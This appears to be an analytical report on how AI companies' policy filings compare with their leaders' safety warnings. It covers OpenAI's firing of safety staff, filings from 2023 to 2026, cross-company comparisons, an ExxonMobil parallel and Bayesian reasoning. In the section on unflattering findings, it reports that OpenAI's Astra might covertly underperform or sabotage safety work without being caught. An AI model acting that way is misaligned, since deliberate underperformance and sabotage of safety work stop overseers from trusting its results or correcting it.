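Within days, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. When the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face break-in. METR was auditing the break-in at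 OpenAI's request, and Korbak was the technical contact for the audit.

The three gave different accounts of what happened to them. Korbak said a manager told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

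Balesni had been working on an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak and two colleagues wrote in their 8 October letter that Balesni had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and understood that senior people supported the work. They denied leaking a story about Astra, OpenAI's newest model, to The Information. They also asked for written rules on working with outside safety groups, saying staff could no longer tell what was allowed.

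The three fired employees believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In a comment translated by the Chinese technology site ifanr, Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but thought OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Without that detail, an outsider can't distinguish a leak of trade secrets from a frank talk with an auditor.

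The available accounts suggest that safety management dismissed Korbak. He said he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Lawyers or security staff may have run the investigation, and such a conspicuous decision probably reached the top executives, but OpenAI hasn't said who made it. Neither side's account involves Global Affairs.

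The dispute also concerned private contact with outsiders and access to email, not the publication of a paper, but it could still affect what researchers write. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

Yet the same letter contains some of the best evidence against the idea that this control was long-standing. The former employees wrote that until the week they were forced out, staff could raise safety concerns and "disagree openly", and OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent experts. They had little reason to flatter the company's past so soon after losing their jobs, although nostalgia may have coloured their account. They worked on testing and monitoring models, so they may not have met the restrictions that Kokotajlo and Brundage described in governance research.

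### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson attacked OpenAI's culture two days after news of the dismissals broke, but for a different reason. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

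Robinson wanted safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power. He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. The chief executive and the research and product leaders set the pace of these releases, not the policy team.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as having led transparency work on the safety team, so he was well placed to notice if lobbyists had been cutting findings from the safety reports. Neither news account mentions such a complaint, but this is only weak evidence that no findings were cut, since a former employee may still have to keep a company's secrets.

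### Unflattering findings that OpenAI published

OpenAI has released a good deal of bad news about its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes failures during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the failures, and it paused access to the model while it wrote new tests and added monitoring.

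A policy team could be comfortable with the bad news in this report because the account suits the company. OpenAI found a problem and then restored limited access with better safeguards, and the report concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", the approach Robinson would condemn in October.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain as public relations. OpenAI wrote in it that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was already sabotaging safety work it didn't like.

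The weakness also casts doubt on OpenAI's tests of how well it can monitor its models, because researchers warned that a misaligned model could lead them to false conclusions. A reviewer who allowed only flattering findings or solved problems into print would have cut the admission from the system card.

OpenAI may have withheld worse findings than the ones it published. State laws such as California's SB 53 may also have required it to disclose some of these. Still, a policy team that controlled everything researchers write would not have let them publish findings this damaging.

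The admissions about Astra also differ in subject from the research that people complained they couldn't publish. The admissions concern how a model behaves, while Kokotajlo and Brundage worked on governance and Cunningham on economics, fields where a paper can directly help or hurt a bill. OpenAI's political staff may therefore influence research close to their own work and leave technical safety reports to research managers. That idea is based on only three former employees, and Dean Ball has been free since July 2026 to write about governance without advance approval, which counts against it, at least for now.

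If this is right, a difference between OpenAI's filings and its technical safety reports is still reasonable evidence of divided authority, because different managers probably controlled them. Agreement between OpenAI's filings and its economic research would be much less informative.

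## What comparisons across time, companies and industries show

A single filing can be explained in several ways, because nobody can see what the company would have written under a different policy chief, for a different government or in answer to a different question. Comparing filings can reveal some of this, but only if most other circumstances stay the same, which has rarely been the case for AI companies.

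### OpenAI's filings from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI sent its comment on AI accountability to the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, in June 2023. Lehane sent his two letters to the White House science office in March and October 2025. In between, Lehane replaced Makanju as head of policy and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, so a difference between the 2023 and 2025 texts could come from either change. OpenAI also sent the NTIA a comment in March 2024, when Makanju and Biden were both still in their posts, and this comment helps separate the effects of the two changes.

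The last four rows of the table count words in each document, including headings. The row on licences leaves out export licences.

| | June 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Biden | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| OpenAI's head of policy | Makanju | Makanju | Lehane | Lehane |
| What officials asked about | Holding AI developers accountable | Models that anyone can download | A plan for American AI dominance | Federal rules that hinder AI |
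| "Catastrophic" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Evaluate", "evaluation" and related words | 13 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Licences or licensing for AI developers | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" or "voluntarily" | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The word counts can mislead. In 2023 OpenAI never used the word "catastrophic", but it devoted a section to "potentially dangerous capabilities" and compared its proposed licences with those in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. It also wrote at length about evaluation, but its existing automated tests covered areas such as erotic, hateful and self-harm content, and it was still "exploring and building" tests for dangerous capabilities.

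Lehane's March 2025 letter contains six words about evaluation, only one of which refers to testing frontier models in general for danger. The others refer to comparing American AI with its rivals, looking for back doors in foreign models, ranking models on a benchmark, choosing purchasing methods, and judging which countries were ready for freer access to American chips.

OpenAI wrote most about catastrophe in its March 2024 filing to the NTIA. It said a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model should assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe and, if the risk was high, reduce it before release. It listed the dangers it tested for, including models that operate autonomously. It wrote of catastrophic risks that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent". It no longer asked for licences and instead supported the voluntary approach of the government's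 AI Safety Institute. It didn't think developers of cheaper models should have to make the same assessments.

OpenAI dropped its request for licences while the same person ran its policy team and the same agency read its comments. In 2024 the agency asked a narrower question, about models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are widely available. That may explain part of the change, but probably not all of it, because OpenAI's advice on assessments applied to expensive models regardless of how a company released them. OpenAI could have proposed a licence in the same paragraph.

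OpenAI also had a commercial reason to discuss danger when it answered the question about weights, because it kept its best models on its own servers and sold access to them. It pointed out that it had been able to stop state-backed hackers from using those models only because they couldn't download them. Counting warnings is a poor way to measure what a company wants from government. OpenAI used the word "catastrophic" most when it was asking developers to assess themselves, and it asked for the strictest regulation in a document that doesn't contain the word.

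Lehane wrote more about safety testing in October 2025 than in March, although officials had asked only about rules that hindered AI. He argued that some of those rules hindered testing. He wanted looser export rules so that companies' vetted staff could study chemical, biological and nuclear risks without a long wait for a licence. He also wanted immunity for responsible companies doing child safety tests under strict containment and approved protocols. He proposed that Congress protect companies from state laws on frontier safety if they volunteered to work with CAISI, the AI Safety Institute's successor. OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that risk assessment could be a condition of a licence, but in October 2025 it proposed letting companies do it voluntarily in exchange for legal protection.

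### A further change in June 2026

OpenAI's message changed again while Lehane was still its policy chief and Trump was still president. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a proposal for federal rules, the company listed "cyber offense, biological misuse, autonomy, alignment" among its concerns and reported early signs of recursive self-improvement. Autonomy and alignment are close to the danger that Lehane had left out fifteen months earlier. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane welcomed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline. In 2025 he had asked the White House for relief from state laws like these.

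The political situation in Washington had also changed. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI published its proposal the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill. But SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the company wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to oversee frontier safety, whereas the administration had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks.

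Divided authority predicts that filings change slowly unless new people write them, and two-track messaging predicts that they vary with the reader. Licences had disappeared from OpenAI's filings by March 2024, which fits neither prediction well because the policy chief and the agency had not changed. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about licensing, as Altman evidently did. The 2025 letters fit both predictions, since the policy chief and the administration were both new. The 2026 proposal is weaker evidence against divided authority than it first appears, because Ann O'Leary had joined as vice president of global policy that January and may have brought in new drafters or written parts of it herself.

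### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in March 2025

Comparing companies avoids some of these problems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same White House request within a week of one another. Their leaders' public warnings are also comparable, because Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If research leaders' influence over policy narrows the gap, Anthropic should have the smallest one.

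Researchers helped found Anthropic, and one of them, Amodei, runs it. In its filing, Anthropic (2025) described "powerful AI" in terms taken from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and expected such systems as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It cited a ten-day-old safety report and disclosed that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in supporting aspects of biological weapons development. It wanted the government to require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI posed them. It came closest to discussing loss of control when it proposed a study of the security needed to keep "sufficient control over" models that act largely on their own.

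Google is a much larger corporation with a research laboratory inside it. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, presented its filing to the public, according to *Google suggests policy reforms to secure U.S. as AI powerhouse* (2025). Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) covers patents, privacy law and government cloud contracts, and mentions Google DeepMind only in the title of a news article cited in a footnote. Google complained that policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, and argued that developers shouldn't be responsible when customers misuse a model. But it did want the government to be able to use voluntary tests to evaluate frontier models for weapons and cyber threats.

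Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a founder as chief executive, and its political office signs its filings. Lehane cited an essay by Altman, much as Anthropic cited one by Amodei, but he used it to describe the coming "leap in prosperity", not to give a warning.

The three filings differ roughly as expected. Anthropic gave the government a specific warning based on its own tests, while OpenAI and Google mentioned similar threats mainly as subjects for cooperation. The words "extinction" and "catastrophic" don't appear in any of the filings. Anthropic's filing is closer to its leaders' warnings about weapons, but it omits the extinction risk they had signed a warning about.

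Three companies are too few to show that structure caused the difference. Anthropic's reputation depends on safety, so a warning to the White House also served its business. Google, which sells cloud computing worldwide, objected to the burden export controls put on cloud providers, whereas Anthropic wanted tighter controls.

Google's later conduct further weakens the case for structure. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposed an industry-backed organisation, under federal oversight, that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, points out that the regulated companies would help to fund and govern this organisation, and that Google wanted it to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race".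 Still, fifteen months after complaining that risk received too much attention, the same corporate office was proposing a new institution to deal with it. OpenAI published its own proposal the same month. Because the two companies have different structures but changed direction together, the cause is more likely to be something outside both of them.

### How Harvard researchers sorted 10,068 responses

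The White House published 10,068 responses to its request, and Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, tried to classify all of them. They read 45 closely and gave the full set to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to identify who sent each response and choose the two labels that best described the sender's outlook. It could choose from six:

- accelerationist, for those who want speed and little regulation
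- responsible AI advocate, for those who stress fairness, transparency and accountability
- open AI innovator, for supporters of open models and data
- safety advocate, for those most concerned with long-term and catastrophic risks
- public interest AI, for those who put rights and equity first
- national security hawk, for those who treat AI as a strategic asset

They discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, including individuals, universities and companies outside technology.

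Carvão and colleagues found almost no advocacy for safety in the industry, with Anthropic "a notable exception". They grouped OpenAI with Meta and Amazon as accelerationists and wrote that OpenAI played down safety in favour of rapid deployment. They counted Google among the accelerationists for wanting federal law to override state laws, but also among the responsible AI advocates for supporting published reports on models. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) found that common themes in the companies' responses matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry stance. Companies with very different policy teams took a similar tone, so Lehane's background can explain only a little of OpenAI's.

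The labels are less precise than they look. Before the full run, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models gave the same label for the type of sender about 99 percent of the time, but for the sender's outlook only about 85 percent. Matching labels can still be wrong, although the researchers later refined the instructions and corrected some errors by hand. They also instructed the model to treat talk of a global AI race or export controls as a sign of a national security hawk. A company that feared a catastrophe but described it in language the Trump administration liked could therefore get the wrong label. Anthropic described its concerns in that language, and the researchers discuss the company under both safety and national security. Their other example of a safety advocate in the industry is Intel, mostly because it promoted security features in computer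 chips.

The analysis is good evidence that Anthropic's filing was unusual. It can't show that the gap between Anthropic's filing and its leaders' public statements was smaller than at other companies, because the researchers compared the filings with one another, not with such statements.

### ExxonMobil's research and its advertisements

Researchers who study the oil industry have internal company documents, which outsiders studying AI companies mostly lack. In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had understood global warming decades earlier. The company accused the journalists of selecting convenient passages and invited people to read the documents for themselves. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017).

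They analysed 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the company formed by their 1999 merger. These were 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications, 32 internal documents and 36 "advertorials", advertisements in the style of opinion articles that ran in the *New York Times*. They recorded whether each document accepted that global warming was real and caused by people, or cast doubt on it. A document that noted only reasonable uncertainties still counted as accepting the point. They also recorded whether each document treated warming as serious and as solvable.

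After that allowance, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and described its authors as activists. In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a formal comment in the same journal. His most serious objection was that the study treated two companies as one. Exxon had done most of the research, while Mobil had paid for most of the advertorials before the merger, so the contrast might show only that two separate firms disagreed.

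Supran and Oreskes replied that their conclusion still held when they took the companies' separate histories into account. The result became stronger when they added advertorials they hadn't known about in 2017. The merged company, which by 2000 employed both the scientists and the advertisers, had also continued the campaign under its own name, running an advertorial that year headed "Unsettled Science".

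Exxon's internal documents show that its managers had been told about the greenhouse effect, which readers couldn't have learned from the published papers alone. James Black, a company scientist, briefed Exxon's management committee on the subject in 1977. In 1982 the company circulated a primer on it among managers and told them not to distribute it outside Exxon. Divided authority, in which scientists understood the problem but managers never read their work, was therefore no longer a plausible excuse.

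The documents are less conclusive about who planned the public message. In a 1988 draft memo, an Exxon public affairs manager proposed that the company stress the uncertainty of the science. The memo comes close to showing that the second message was deliberate, but it doesn't show who approved each advertorial or what that person had read.

ExxonMobil and the AI companies differ in important ways. The advertorials expressed doubt about a scientific finding, whereas Lehane left out a danger without denying it, and experts disagree much more about that danger than about the finding. Exxon circulated its frankest warnings privately, and ExxonMobil published its doubts in a national newspaper. AI executives instead give their warnings on stage, while their companies submit milder text to a government office. Altman has publicly described the risk of losing control of AI, but no available document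 shows whether he, or anyone else who knew of the risk, read the filing before it went out.

### How much one document could change the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a document might matter. Suppose an investigator thinks divided authority and two-track messaging are equally likely explanations of a gap, and ignores all others, including the companies' own account. The odds are then 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies these odds by how many times as likely each new piece of evidence is under one explanation as under the other.

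Suppose the investigator learns that staff objected to the company's position, and that this is 1.5 times as likely under divided authority as under two-track messaging. The ratio is small because employees might object just as loudly to a deliberate deception. Proof then emerges that one executive knowingly approved both the public warning and the filing that left it out. If this is 4 times as likely under two-track messaging, the investigator divides the odds of divided authority by 4.

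| Evidence so far | Odds, divided authority to two-track messaging | Probability of divided authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Staff dissent | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Staff dissent and proof of approval | 0.375 to 1 | about 27% |

The last probability is 0.375 ÷ 1.375. It is above zero because the executive might have approved the two texts months apart without noticing the conflict, or relied on another department to reconcile them.

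Multiplying in this way assumes that, whether divided authority or two-track messaging is true, learning about the dissent doesn't change how likely proof of approval is. That could easily be wrong. Employees who object to a filing may force an executive to read it beside the speeches, which would make knowing approval more common even in a company with divided authority. If the proof were then only twice as likely under two-track messaging as under divided authority, the odds of divided authority would be 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43 percent.

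Another mistake would be to count the same evidence twice. Two anonymous people have described a split between OpenAI's researchers and its policy staff. If their accounts were independent and each multiplied the odds by 1.5, even odds would rise to 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69 percent. If both people were repeating the same story, the second account would add nothing, and the probability should stay at the 60 percent reached after the first.

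Nobody outside OpenAI has yet seen proof that an executive knowingly approved both texts, but this is only weak evidence of divided authority if such proof seldom becomes public. If it would come out 20 percent of the time under two-track messaging and 5 percent under divided authority, which gives the same factor of 4, it would stay hidden 80 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. Not finding it would then multiply the odds of divided authority by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and raise its probability only from 60 to 64 percent.
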